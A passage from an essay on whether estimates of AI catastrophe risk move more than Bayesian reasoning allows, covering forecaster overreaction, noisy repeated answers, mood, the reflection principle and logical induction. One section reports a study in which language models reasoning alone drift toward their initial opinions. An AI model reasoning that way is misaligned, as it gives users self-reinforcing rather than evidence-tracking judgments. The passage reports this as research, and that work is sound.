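A bad first guess can lead to both underreaction and excess movement. Suppose the evidence supports 20%, but a forecaster starts at 60%, later moves to 30%, and then learns the answer. The revision to 30% was too small, but the expected total movement is 0.26, which exceeds the forecaster's initial uncertainty of 0.24. Moving all the way to 20% would have raised the expected movement to 0.32. The better revision does worse on the movement test because it corrects more of the original mistake.

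Someone whose p(doom) has just changed a lot shouldn't shrink the change to look more like a superforecaster. If the old number was careless, a large correction may be the best response, although they should not expect to need many more.

### Jumpy election forecasts

Forecasters and statisticians have argued about the same issue in elections, where websites publish a new probability of victory every day. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, discussed it in a 2017 paper on election predictions as martingales. In Caprini's summary, a forecast should be near 50% when the outcome is very uncertain and, less intuitively, should also move very little.

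The movement identity supports this for a forecaster who expects to remain uncertain. Someone who is at 50% in June and expects to be close to 50% in September expects their uncertainty to fall very little, so they should expect almost no movement. Going from 50% to 70% and back would add 0.08 to their movement and leave them exactly as uncertain as before.

The identity doesn't require every forecast to stay steady, however. If a court will rule in July on whether the leading candidate may stand, a forecast may need to change sharply then. Taleb's advice is right when most of the useful information will arrive late, but whether it will depends on the election and can't be derived from probability theory.

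The statistician Andrew Gelman and three colleagues argued in a 2020 paper, which Caprini quotes, that a forecast should already include any swing the forecaster can anticipate. Suppose a candidate's polls usually rise after the party convention and then fall back. A forecast that simply follows the polls will do the same, so anyone who knows the pattern can predict its next change. According to a post on Gelman's blog, *On the ethics of pollsters or journalists or political scientists betting* (2023), forecasts made from simple poll averages violate the martingale property in this way.

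The post expresses less confidence in Taleb's remedy. It accepts that forecasts of the vote should probably not move much until shortly before the election, but raises the question of what happens if the starting forecast is badly wrong. To keep the forecast stable, a forecaster must then start with a great deal of uncertainty, and the post questions how much would be reasonable. A forecast can be smooth because the forecaster weighed everything at the start or because they ignore the news.

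Adding information that rarely changes can steady a forecast. Atanasov and colleagues give the example of FiveThirtyEight's two models for the 2016 presidential election. One used only polls, while the other also used economic indicators and other stable information, and its forecasts changed by smaller amounts. Someone who bases p(doom) partly on slow-moving considerations, such as how well humanity has handled earlier dangerous technologies, should likewise change their estimate less than someone who follows the latest AI model release. Stability alone doesn't show whether those considerations deserve that weight.

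### Language models that argue themselves into their first guess

Language models also produce probabilities, and researchers can ask them thousands of questions. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's first opinion predicts how its opinion will change as it reasons. They fitted a straight line:

change in belief = slope × initial belief + constant

The slope is the Martingale Score. For a Bayesian it should be zero on average. A positive slope means that the higher a model's initial belief, the more it tends to rise (or the less it tends to fall).

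The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, on questions from forecasting sites, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model read each piece of reasoning and rated the belief it expressed. When the models reasoned step by step on their own, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions. A score of 0.037 means that a belief that starts 50 points higher is expected to gain about 1.9 points more with each step of reasoning.

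The models therefore tended to strengthen their initial views, which resembles confirmation bias more than the human forecasters' excess movement. Random errors in rating the initial beliefs would push the slope below zero, so they can't explain these results. Having two copies of a model debate each other seemed to help with forecasting, where none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero. On the other two kinds of question, many debate scores were still positive.

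On the forecasting questions, setups with scores further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores. He et al. report that a model with a score of zero would do slightly better than always answering 50%, and one with a score of 0.04 would do worse. The six models were weak forecasters, and all date from 2024 or early 2025. Far more capable models have since replaced them, so the result is limited evidence about how current systems forecast.

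The score also misses consistent shifts in one direction, which matter for p(doom). If a model raised every estimate by ten points whenever it thought for longer, the constant would be 10 points and the slope would be zero. The model would violate conservation of expected evidence every time and still get a perfect score. So would a person whose p(doom) rose by the same amount each time they thought about AI, whatever their starting estimate.

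The models received no outside evidence while they reasoned, so the study measures how their opinions change through reasoning alone, not how well they would respond to news.

### What carries over to AI catastrophe

None of these forecasters was working on a question like p(doom). Half of the tournament questions that Atanasov and colleagues studied closed within 81 days. Participants could see their scores and accuracy rankings, so they could learn from their mistakes. Someone who estimates the risk of catastrophe by 2100 gets no score for decades, if ever.

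The questions also tended to favor small revisions. The status quo survived in 77% of the questions that had one. Small revisions were strongly linked to accuracy on questions where a deadline passed and nothing happened, because forecasters do well on these by lowering their probabilities a little at a time. On the other questions, the link was weak and not statistically significant. Atanasov and colleagues warn that the link might not hold where sudden large shifts are common. If AI risk depends on a few breakthroughs or accidents, a good forecaster may need to make large revisions.

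People's updating habits may carry over better. How often a person revised their forecasts on one half of their questions had a correlation of 0.98 with how often they revised on the other half. For the size of revisions, the correlation was 0.79. A person who overreacts to news about elections and wars may well do the same with AI, and they could find out whether they overreact from their record on questions that resolve soon. Nobody in these studies checked whether the habits extend to questions that stay open for decades.

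Tournament forecasters moved too much even though they learned the answers within months. People who estimate p(doom) don't get that feedback, and its absence gives no reason to expect them to do better. They also see a lot of weak evidence long before the question could resolve, and Augenblick and colleagues found overreaction under those conditions. On the other hand, some of them have defended a number in public for years. They may be more prone to confirmation bias than volunteers answering questions about foreign governments, and that bias would make them move less.

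Even so, moving 20% more than the Bayesian standard, as the tournament's forecasters did, would not be enough to explain the swings that Christiano described. One trip from 33% to 66% and back takes up nearly all the movement that a Bayesian at 33% should ever expect. Two such trips in a month would already come to about twice that total.

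## Why do estimates change when people have learned nothing new?

A person's stated estimates can change even when her credence doesn't. Suppose no evidence changes Ana's 10% credence in catastrophe for a year, and a friend asks her for the number every Sunday. She can't tell exactly what her credence is, so she says 13% one week, 8% the next and 11% the week after.

### A steady credence with noisy reports

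Each of Ana's reports is her credence plus an error. Call two successive errors e₁ and e₂, and suppose that they average zero and have a variance of s². Her credence is the same both times, so it cancels when we subtract one report from the other. The square of the change is

(e₂ − e₁)² = e₁² + e₂² − 2e₁e₂

The first two terms average s² each. If the errors are independent, the last term averages zero, so each new report adds 2s² to her expected movement.

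If the errors have a standard deviation of three points, s² is 0.0009 and each new report adds 0.0018. A Bayesian at 10% should expect a lifetime total of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and

0.09 ÷ 0.0018 = 50

Ana's estimate therefore moves as much in about fifty weekly reports as it should be expected to move in a lifetime, without her learning anything. If her friend asked every day, this would take about seven weeks.

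The time between reports helps to distinguish noise from real changes of mind. Noise adds the same amount of movement whether two reports are an hour or a year apart, while real changes accumulate. Suppose evidence does arrive, evenly over ten years, and Ana responds to it correctly. Her credence then contributes about 0.009 of movement a year.

| Time between two reports | Expected squared change from evidence | Expected squared change from noise | Share due to noise |
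|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.00017 | 0.0018 | 91% |
| One year | 0.009 | 0.0018 | 17% |

Her friend would learn very little from comparing this Sunday's number with last Sunday's, but quite a lot from comparing it with last year's.

Noise also makes the changes in her reports partly predictable. If her credence is steady at 10% and she has just said 14%, her expected next answer is four points lower. Someone who mistakes the 14% for her credence will think she is violating conservation of expected evidence.

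Rounding can make a tiny change look large. In a study of judgments about Irish weather, people gave about 55% of their answers in multiples of five (Costello and Watts, 2012, *Surprisingly Rational*). If Ana rounds to the nearest multiple of five and her credence rises from 12.4% to 12.6%, her reported estimate rises from 10% to 15%.

The figure of fifty reports depends on the errors being independent, and they may not be. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people tried to press a key every three seconds, up to a thousand times. Their errors were correlated over long stretches. Most changes from one press to the next were small, but a few were very large, and large changes tended to follow large ones.

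Estimating three seconds is very different from estimating the risk of catastrophe. But if Ana's errors also persist, with a correlation of 0.8 from one week to the next, each report adds only 2s² × (1 − 0.8) = 0.00036. She would then need 250 reports, or nearly five years, to reach 0.09. The movement test is bad at detecting slow noise like this, and her friend could easily mistake it for a real change of mind.

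### How much do repeated answers vary?

The three-point error was an assumption. Sundh, Zhu and colleagues measured the variation directly in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, using four experiments in which people answered each question three times. Three were about English weather. In the fourth, 111 people answered questions about one-off future events, such as an early general election in the UK.

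For these future events, they estimated that a person whose answers average m will give answers with a variance of

0.156 × m(1 − m) − 0.006

Combining this with the noise calculation gives:

| Average answer | Standard deviation | Movement added by each new answer | New answers needed to use up a lifetime's expected movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 points | 0.066 | About 4 |
| 20% | 14 points | 0.038 | About 4 |
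| 10% | 9 points | 0.016 | About 6 |

Augenblick and Rabin thought an error of 13 points at 50% was implausibly large for tournament forecasters. People in the future-events experiment varied even more, but they had little time to think. The experiment followed the same design as a weather experiment in which participants gave 120 answers in half an hour, or one every 15 seconds. Someone who has thought about AI risk for years and remembers their last estimate should vary less.

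The variation was greatest near 50%. Someone whose p(doom) is 2% may therefore look steadier than someone at 50% without having thought about it more carefully.

Some of this variation probably arises while people are working out the answer, not when they report it. Sanborn and colleagues describe an experiment in which people combined several clues to make a decision and later saw the same clues again. The experimenters attributed two-thirds of the noise to randomness in the reasoning. Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues, in *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*, also asked people to repeat their judgments, and concluded that some of the variation was meaningful and not just noise. Ana may be making a new estimate every Sunday rather than misreporting a settled 10%.

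### Holding part of the evidence in mind

Carlsmith passes on Katja Grace's suggestion that a person may be able to hold only some of their evidence in mind at once, and that different considerations may stand out on different days. Their estimate could then change without any new evidence.

Suppose Ana starts at odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, and knows four independent arguments about AI risk. Two are alarming, with likelihood ratios of 4 and 2, and two are reassuring, with ratios of 1/2 and 1/4. They cancel out, so if she considered all four she would stay at 20%. But on any given day she can think of only two.

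| Arguments in mind | Ana's estimate |
|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 67% |
| 4 and 1/2 | 33% |
| 4 and 1/4 | 20% |
| 2 and 1/2 | 20% |
| 2 and 1/4 | 11% |
| 1/2 and 1/4 | 3% |

Her estimate could be 67% on Monday and 3% on Tuesday even if she read nothing in between. Each estimate is correct given the arguments she has in mind that day, but neither is based on everything she knows.

Partial recall can also make an estimate stable but wrong. If all four arguments had a ratio of 2, Ana would reach 80% by considering all of them. If she recalled only two each day, she would say 50% every day, whichever two they were.

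Psychologists have proposed something similar for probability judgments in general. In sampling models, people think of a few cases and count how often the event happens in them. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, give the example of someone at a village fair who wonders whether they can knock a coconut off a stick, and who can remember earlier throws or imagine new ones. Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe, so anyone who estimates p(doom) this way has to imagine how the future might go.

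A few imagined cases are a poor guide to a probability. Someone who pictures one throw and sees the coconut fall shouldn't conclude that they will certainly hit it. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose that people correct for the small sample. If the event happens in k out of n imagined cases, the estimate is

(k + β) ÷ (n + 2β)

where β sets the size of the correction. With β = 1, one success in one throw gives 2/3 instead of 100%.

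Sundh and colleagues estimated that people used about six cases per judgment about future events, with a β of about 0.3. Suppose Ana's underlying credence is 20%, meaning that 20% of the futures she could imagine end in catastrophe. Each time someone asks for her estimate, she imagines six new futures.

| Imagined futures with a catastrophe | Chance | Ana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 5% |
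| One | 39% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 35% |
| Three or more | 10% | 50% or higher |

Someone with an underlying credence of 50% would usually answer 35%, 50% or 65%. These are close to Christiano's 33%, 50% and 66%, but people who think in halves and thirds would also give those numbers.

The cases that come to mind are unlikely to be a fair sample. When people name as many animals as they can, they tend to follow one animal with a similar one. If futures come to mind in the same way, thinking of one grim scenario will remind Ana of another, and her six futures will contain less information than six independent ones.

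The examples in a question can also affect people's estimates. *The samplr package*, a paper on software for simulating these models, cites evidence that people give lower probabilities when a question mentions unlikely examples. Carlsmith once asked a colleague how to picture AI killing everyone, and the colleague answered "whirling knives". Someone who has just heard that answer may find doom less plausible than someone who had to think of their own example.

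### Is there a coherent credence underneath?

To find out whether people have consistent beliefs behind their noisy answers, Costello and Watts reanalyzed an experiment that Costello had run for a different purpose. In it, 83 people estimated the chance of various kinds of weather on a random day in Ireland. For each of 12 pairs, such as cloudy and cold, people estimated the chance of each kind of weather, of both together, and of at least one of them.

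The individual answers were often inconsistent. In 49% of cases, people gave "both" a higher probability than one of its parts, which is impossible. But the laws of probability also require that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

and on a scale from 0 to 100, people's answers gave an average of 0.66 for this sum. The individual sums varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 points, but they were centered almost exactly where they should be.

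Costello and Watts explain this by supposing that people count cases from memory and misread each one with probability d. If the true proportion is P, the average answer is

(1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = (1 − 2d) × P + d

These errors pull answers towards 50%. The sum above adds two probabilities and subtracts two, so the pull cancels out. In a second experiment, with 66 people, Costello and Watts used other sums that should equal zero but in which one or two of the errors don't cancel. For example, the chance of "cold and windy" plus the chance of "cold and not windy", minus the chance of "cold", should be zero. Sums like this, with one error left over, averaged 25 points, and those with two averaged 51, about twice as much, as the theory predicts.

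These results suggest that people's answers contain more order than any single answer shows, but they don't establish that misread memories are the cause. Crupi and Tentori (2016) criticize the claim that noise accounts for the well-known biases in probability judgment. Zhu and colleagues' correction produces the same average pull towards 50% without any misreading. In their first experiment, which used closely related kinds of weather such as icy and frosty, their model was the best fit for 40 of 59 people, and the misreading model was the best fit for 18.

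The variation in people's repeated answers is also evidence that they correct for a small sample rather than misread cases. If they misread cases, they will sometimes count an event they have never seen, so their answers will vary. People who correct for a small sample will count zero cases and make the same correction every time, so their answers will be steady and above zero. Sundh and colleagues found this second pattern in all four experiments taken as a whole, though it was statistically clear for only a minority of individuals.

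### Mood and vividness

A sad story can make unrelated dangers seem more common. In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read an account of a tragic event and then estimate how often various misfortunes happen. Reading the story raised people's estimates for all the misfortunes. The increases were no larger for risks that resembled the one in the story, although Johnson and Tversky had expected them to be. A happy story lowered estimates by a comparable amount.

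Someone who reads about a death from leukemia might learn a little about the risk of leukemia, but nothing about the risk of house fires. If their estimates of both risks rise, the likely cause is mood.

A later experiment found that a bad mood doesn't always raise estimates. In *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues (2003) studied 973 Americans after the September 11 attacks. People prompted to feel afraid gave higher estimates of risk, while people prompted to feel angry gave lower ones. Alarming news about AI could therefore raise or lower a reader's p(doom), depending on whether it makes them afraid of AI or angry at the companies building it. Neither experiment was about AI, and neither followed the same people from one mood to another, so we can't use them to estimate how much of anyone's volatility comes from mood.

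Carlsmith describes a related effect, in which something he already believed suddenly feels real. In April 2023, he saw a paper in which 25 AI characters in a small simulated town organized a Valentine's Day party. At a gut level, he found it more plausible that we live in a simulation. Yet a friend had told him months earlier to expect simulations like this, and he hadn't doubted it.

By Ville's inequality, evidence that someone strongly expects can't raise their credence by much. If Carlsmith had been 95% sure that he would see such a paper, seeing it should have multiplied his credence by at most 1.05, for example from 20% to 21%. He concludes that his gut estimate hadn't reflected information he already had.

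He had the same experience with language models. He expected them to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he first used one of the new ones. For years he had treated his lack of gut-level fear as a reason to doubt the arguments for AI risk, because gut feelings can be more reliable than explicit reasoning. He still thinks they can be, but he now gives less weight to his lack of fear about AI. He compares his experience to that of young men who go to war knowing that their friends may die and are still unprepared when it happens.

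A vivid experience can therefore correct an estimate that was too low or distort one that was reasonable. Carlsmith can't tell which has happened just from feeling more worried, so he has to check whether the experience contained anything he hadn't expected.

*You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* suggests that people should leave their moods out of the numbers they give. If they do, their stated estimates will be steadier than their fears. But they can do this only if they can tell how much of an estimate comes from their mood, and Johnson and Tversky's results suggest that mood can affect judgments about things unrelated to its cause.

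### Can averaging recover a coherent credence?

If Ana's errors are independent and centered on a steady credence, she can remove most of the error by averaging her reports. Averaging nine reports with three-point errors reduces the error to one point. Over 48 weeks, the errors in her weekly reports would add about 0.086 of spurious movement to her record. If she averaged each group of four reports and compared only the averages, they would add about 0.005.

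Some evidence suggests that averaging one's own guesses makes them more accurate. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then asked them to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging helped about a tenth as much as adding another person's guess when the second guess was immediate, and about a third as much when it came three weeks later.

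The delay probably helped because people had partly forgotten their first answer and their reasons for it. For p(doom), a delay has a drawback, because real news may arrive in the meantime. If a discovery moves Ana from 10% to 30% halfway through a month, her average for the month will be 20%, an estimate she never held.

Noise also matters in forecasting. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Ville Satopää and colleagues, 2021) analyzed data from the same series of tournaments that Augenblick and Rabin used. The organizers had improved accuracy by training forecasters, putting them in teams and identifying the most talented. The paper found that all three methods worked partly by reducing noise. But its model infers noise from the answers of many forecasters, so it doesn't show how much any one person's answers would vary if they were asked twice.

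Carlsmith wondered whether Grace's suggestion changes anything, since the average of someone's fluctuating estimates may still have to obey the Bayesian constraint. A reader pointed him to the movement identity, and he replied that he was interested in what applies to a person who can consider only part of their evidence.

For such a person, the average doesn't have to follow that rule. In the case where Ana knows four arguments, each with a ratio of 2, she says 50% every day because she can think of only two. Suppose she is about to learn a fifth argument, which will have a ratio of either 2 or 1/2. From then on she will think of two of the five, with every pair equally likely. The new argument is in four of the ten possible pairs.

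If the new argument is alarming, every pair still gives 50%, so her average stays where it is. If it is reassuring, the four pairs that include it give 20%, and her average falls to

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%

Her average can fall but can't rise, which violates conservation of expected evidence. A new alarming argument doesn't raise it because she can think of that argument only by leaving out an equally alarming old one.

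The average of her estimates can also differ from the credence that her full evidence supports. In the earlier case, where the four arguments canceled out and her credence should have been 20%, her six possible estimates average about 26%. If she always forgets the same argument, averaging her estimates won't correct for it.

Carlsmith's idea does better under the sampling models, although the average is still biased. With the formula (1 − 2d) × P + d, it would settle at these levels:

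| Underlying credence | Average answer if d = 0.04 | Average answer if d = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 13% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 87% | 70% |

The first value of d is roughly what Sundh and colleagues found for future events, and the second is what Costello and Watts found for weather. If d stays the same, the average moves by a fixed fraction of any change in the underlying credence, so when the expected change in the credence is zero, the expected change in the average is also zero. Ana's averages could therefore satisfy the constraint from month to month and still be much too high.

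Correcting for this by moving every average away from 50% would be risky. Costello and Watts (2018), in *Probability Theory Plus Noise*, argue that noise pulls people's estimates of how often things happen towards the middle but pushes their inferences away from it. An estimate of p(doom) relies heavily on inference, so its bias could go either way.

Averaging can even make a set of answers less coherent. Costello and Watts describe an experiment by Håkan Nilsson and colleagues in which people judged the same probabilities twice. People sometimes rated two events happening together as more likely than one of them alone, and this error was more common in the averages of their two answers than in the individual answers. Costello and Watts attribute this to rounding, because answers in multiples of ten often tie and averaging breaks the ties. Suppose Ana says on Monday that an AI takeover has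 a 20% chance, and that a takeover that kills most people also has a 20% chance. On Tuesday she says 20% and 30%. Monday's answers are coherent, but Tuesday's make the deadly takeover more likely than a takeover of any kind, and her averages of 20% and 25% make the same error.

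## When can a reasonable thinker depart from the constraint?

Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem about an idealized person. Ana satisfies it while she waits for her safety test because she knows both possible results, knows how she will respond to each, and will forget nothing before the result arrives. People who estimate p(doom) rarely meet all three conditions.

### What the theorem takes for granted

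| Assumption | How it could fail for Ana | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| She has considered every hypothesis | A colleague describes a route to catastrophe that she had never imagined | Her credence can jump, and the updating rule doesn't say how far |
| She knows what evidence she might receive | A company keeps quiet about a failed test and she doesn't notice | Her credence can drift in a predictable direction |
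| She forgets nothing | She no longer remembers why an argument once seemed weak to her | Her credence can move away from what she used to know |
| She sees at once everything that follows from what she knows | She spends a weekend working through an argument | Her credence can change without new evidence |
| She is certain what her own credences are | She can't tell whether she is at 15% or 25% | She can't check whether she satisfies the constraint, and some philosophers doubt that it still binds her |

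Silence is the kind of evidence people most easily overlook. Suppose the company running Ana's test always announces a clean result but announces a failed one only half the time. Of her 100 slices, 64 now contain a clean announcement, 18 a failed one, and 18 silence. The company is silent only when the test has caught deception, so silence should move her to 33.3%. If she treats it as no news and stays at 20%, her expected credence is

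0.64 × 12.5% + 0.18 × 33.3% + 0.18 × 20% = 8% + 6% + 3.6% = 17.6%

She starts at 20%, so she should expect to become less worried on average, simply because she ignores what the company didn't say.

New hypotheses are harder to deal with, because Bayesian updating moves credence among possibilities that were there from the start and has no rule for one that Ana had never thought of. She can still leave room for surprises. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that she will hear of a new danger this year, that it would add ten points to her estimate, and that otherwise nothing would change, she should add five points now, even without knowing what the danger is. If she thinks she is just as likely to hear of an equally important new safeguard, she should leave her estimate alone.

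### The reflection principle

The theorem concerns the credences that Ana's evidence would support. What she will actually believe next year is another matter, because she might panic, forget things or join a cult. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a requirement that covers her actual future beliefs. His reflection principle requires a present credence to match the credence one expects one's future self to hold. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it like this:

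P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

P₀ is Ana's credence now and P₁ is her credence later. If she supposes that her later credence in A will be r, her current credence in A under that supposition should also be r. This means she should treat her future self as an expert.

Van Fraassen supported the principle with a betting argument. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that her p(doom) will be 60% in a year's time. She doesn't think much of this future fear, though, and even supposing that she reaches 60%, she puts catastrophe at only 20%. A bookmaker offers her two deals today:

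- Ana sells him, for $20, a ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe occurs. The sale goes ahead only if she reaches 60%.
- He pays her $20 if she reaches 60%, and she pays him $20 if she doesn't.

She considers both deals fair. If she reaches 60%, the bookmaker sells the ticket back to her for $60, a price she will then also consider fair. She loses $40 on the ticket and wins $20 on the side bet. If she doesn't reach 60%, no ticket changes hands and she loses $20 on the side bet. Either way, she is $20 poorer.

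### Forgetting, drugs and a persuasive friend

Philosophers soon found cases in which following the reflection principle is clearly unreasonable. David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. If you learn that you are about to take LSQ, the principle requires you to be 99% sure right away that you can fly.

William Talbott's example involves ordinary forgetting rather than a drug. You are eating spaghetti, and you know that you will eventually forget this dinner and remember only that you have spaghetti about 10% of the time. Under the principle, you should now be 10% sure that you are eating spaghetti, even though the plate is in front of you.

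In Frank Arntzenius's example, you don't even forget anything. Some monks toss a coin to decide whether to take you to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the voyage with memories of mountains. You go through the mountains. When you arrive, your memories are genuine, but you are only 50% sure that they are, because you would have the same ones if you had gone by sea.

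In a later reply, van Fraassen (1995) compared most of his critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgment when he heard the Sirens. Van Fraassen also defended a more general version of his principle without relying on bets.

Briggs keeps the reflection principle but adds two conditions. The person must be certain that they will update by the rule of conditional probability, and certain that whatever they take as evidence will be true. If both conditions hold, and the person knows their present credences and has a complete list of the evidence they might receive, the principle follows from the laws of probability. The first condition fails in both the LSQ and forgotten spaghetti examples.

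Hardly anyone can be certain of either condition, so Briggs also gives a rule for people who doubt themselves:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the expected distortion, meaning how far Ana expects r to exceed the credence that her evidence will support. Briggs illustrates it with an example from Patrick Maher. Your friend Persi, a magician, tells you that a coin has landed heads. There is a 90% chance that he knows, and otherwise he is guessing. He is so persuasive that you will be 100% sure he is right. His report makes heads only 95% likely (90% plus half of the remaining 10%), so D is five points. If you learn beforehand that Persi will convince you of heads, you should move to 95%. With LSQ, the distortion is so large that learning your future belief shouldn't change your present one.

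According to Briggs, the bookmaker exposed Ana's self-doubt, not incoherence. Incoherent beliefs can't all fit together, but Ana's do. She thinks she may panic, and she may be right. If she panics, she will overpay for a ticket, and if she doesn't, she has merely lost a fair bet. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) defends a similar conclusion. Once we drop what it calls "dubious infallibility assumptions", someone who updates correctly but violates reflection no longer faces a sure loss, while someone who follows a different updating rule still does.

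Some apparent counterexamples to the constraint fail. Briggs discusses a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and for good reasons. Briggs thinks she should lower her confidence now, rather than wait for the evidence against her hypothesis, because she expects to respond correctly to true evidence. Similarly, someone who has just discovered a seemingly brilliant argument for or against doom should consider how long they remained convinced by earlier arguments that seemed just as good.

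*A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn, 2023) adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting. Roughly, people who know they have lost information should defer to what they think they believed when they still had it. If Ana remembers that she studied an argument for a month and decided it was weak, that memory should still count against the argument after she has forgotten her reasons.

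### Should Ana trust a more frightened Ana?

Carlsmith faces this question because he expects advanced AI to frighten him more in person than it does from a distance. He calls it a judgment call. He tends to trust his future self, who will have much more data, and he thinks a soldier on the ground understands a casualty better than a journalist who has the correct count. He also insists that if he meets advanced AI and finds it *less* frightening than he expected, he should take that reaction just as seriously.

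Briggs's rule lets us estimate how much to trust a future self, rather than choose between trusting and ignoring it. Suppose Ana thinks her credence in AI catastrophe next year is equally likely to be 60% or 10%. She trusts the lower figure completely, but suspects that the higher one would be partly due to panic.

| Expected distortion at 60% | What reaching 60% should mean to her now | Her credence today |
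|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% |
| 20 points | 40% | 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25% |
| 40 points | 20% | 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15% |

A credence of 20% today would therefore imply that she expects her credence when frightened to be 30 points too high. If an error that large seems implausible to her, 20% is too low.

A thinker who knows she makes mistakes may still be bound by the constraint. Briggs discusses Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock's character "Rational Joe", who sometimes reads too much into his evidence and sometimes too little, but expects these errors to cancel out, so his expected future credence still equals his present one. Ordinary noise and changes of mood are compatible with the constraint as long as they don't push credences more in one direction than in the other.

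The people around Ana may also change how she reasons. Briggs gives the example of an agnostic who is considering a doctoral program where every professor thinks people may choose what to believe, and who expects to leave it believing in God. Briggs thinks the student should defer to their future self if they expect the program to teach them to notice real evidence, but not if they expect it to ruin their standards. If they expect some of each, they should move partway.

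Ana would be in the same position if she considered joining a research group where nearly everyone puts the probability of doom above 50%. She can be confident that her estimate would rise, but she can't be sure whether it would rise because her colleagues know more or because she spends every day with them. People who join a company that builds AI and expect their estimates to fall have the same problem.

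### Changing one's mind by thinking

A perfect Bayesian is already certain of every mathematical truth and every logical consequence of what they know, because the laws of probability require a credence of 1 in anything that must be true. Nobody has this ability, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

Suppose someone asks Ana whether a particular distant digit of π is a 7, and she gives it a 10% chance. She already knows enough maths to calculate the digit in principle. If she does, her credence will go to 100% or 0% without any evidence from the outside world. Yet before she starts, she thinks there is a 10% chance of ending at 100% and a 90% chance of ending at 0%, so her expected credence is still 10%.

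She can think about p(doom) in the same way. Say she has read an argument that AI systems will resist correction, and plans to spend a weekend checking it. She thinks there is a 25% chance that it will hold up and take her to 50%, and a 75% chance that she will find a flaw and fall to 10%:

0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 12.5% + 7.5% = 20%

Her present 20% is consistent with this. If she expected the weekend to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it before the weekend.

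The ordinary theorem doesn't prove that she must reason like this, because it assumes she has already thought of everything. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues supplied a substitute by describing a procedure that assigns credences to mathematical statements and revises them day by day as it computes for longer. It works like a market where simple computer programs trade tickets on whether each statement is true. The credences are the prices, and the procedure sets them so that no program can make an unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss.

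If a reasoner's beliefs drifted predictably, a program in such a market could easily exploit it by buying before the price rose. A reasoner using the procedure therefore ends up with something close to the reflection principle, in that its expectation of a quantity today is roughly what it expects its expectation to be on a chosen later day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which presents the same procedure, explains that a reasoner using it doesn't expect its future beliefs to be wrong, on net, in any particular direction.

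These guarantees hold only in the long run. The match improves as the days pass, but it could be poor on any given day, and the procedure is far too slow to use on a real question. Ana can't claim the guarantees for herself, but she can learn from them that a reasoner can avoid a predictable average drift without knowing everything that follows from its information. Because she isn't logically omniscient, she changes her mind while thinking, but that doesn't excuse her if she always expects thinking to make her more worried.

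This is also relevant to the reader who attributed most of their frequent five-point changes to working through arguments. The movement identity requires only that the expected change be zero at every step. If that is approximately true of their reasoning, the identity limits changes that come from thought as well as those that come from news.

### Learning something one can't put into words

Strict Bayesian updating also requires a statement that Ana becomes certain of, such as "the test caught deception". Many experiences don't provide one. Suppose she watches a demonstration of a new AI system and goes from 40% to 70% sure that it understands its own situation, but can't say exactly what convinced her.

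The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If Ana puts doom at 35% if the system understands its situation and at 10% if it doesn't, she started at

0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%

and the demonstration takes her to

0.7 × 35% + 0.3 × 10% = 27.5%

Jeffrey gave the name radical probabilism to the view that reasonable changes of credence needn't start from a certainty. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski, in his essay *Radical Probabilism*, defends a version that drops the demand for strict updating but keeps conservation of expected evidence. Ana should therefore have recognized before the demonstration that her impression might also go the other way. For instance, she might have had a 40% chance of becoming 70% sure that the system understands its situation and a 60% chance of becoming only 20% sure. Her p(doom) would have risen to 27.5% in the first case and fallen to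 15% in the second, and the average weighted by those chances is 20%.

A mathematical result in *Superconditioning* (2024) explains why the constraint still applies when the updating rule doesn't. The paper proves that we can represent a move from one credence to a set of possible later ones as ordinary Bayesian updating if and only if a general form of the reflection principle connects them. So if and only if Ana's possible reactions balance, there is some richer description of the world in which she was simply updating on evidence, even if nobody could write that description down.

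Someone who can't name the evidence behind a change in their p(doom) hasn't necessarily made a mistake. But a hunch they can't put into words isn't evidence if it could only have raised their estimate, however strongly they feel it.

### Can ambiguous evidence make a drift rational?

Everyone discussed so far keeps some version of the constraint for people who trust their own future judgment. In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that even those people can sometimes expect their credence to move in one direction on average.

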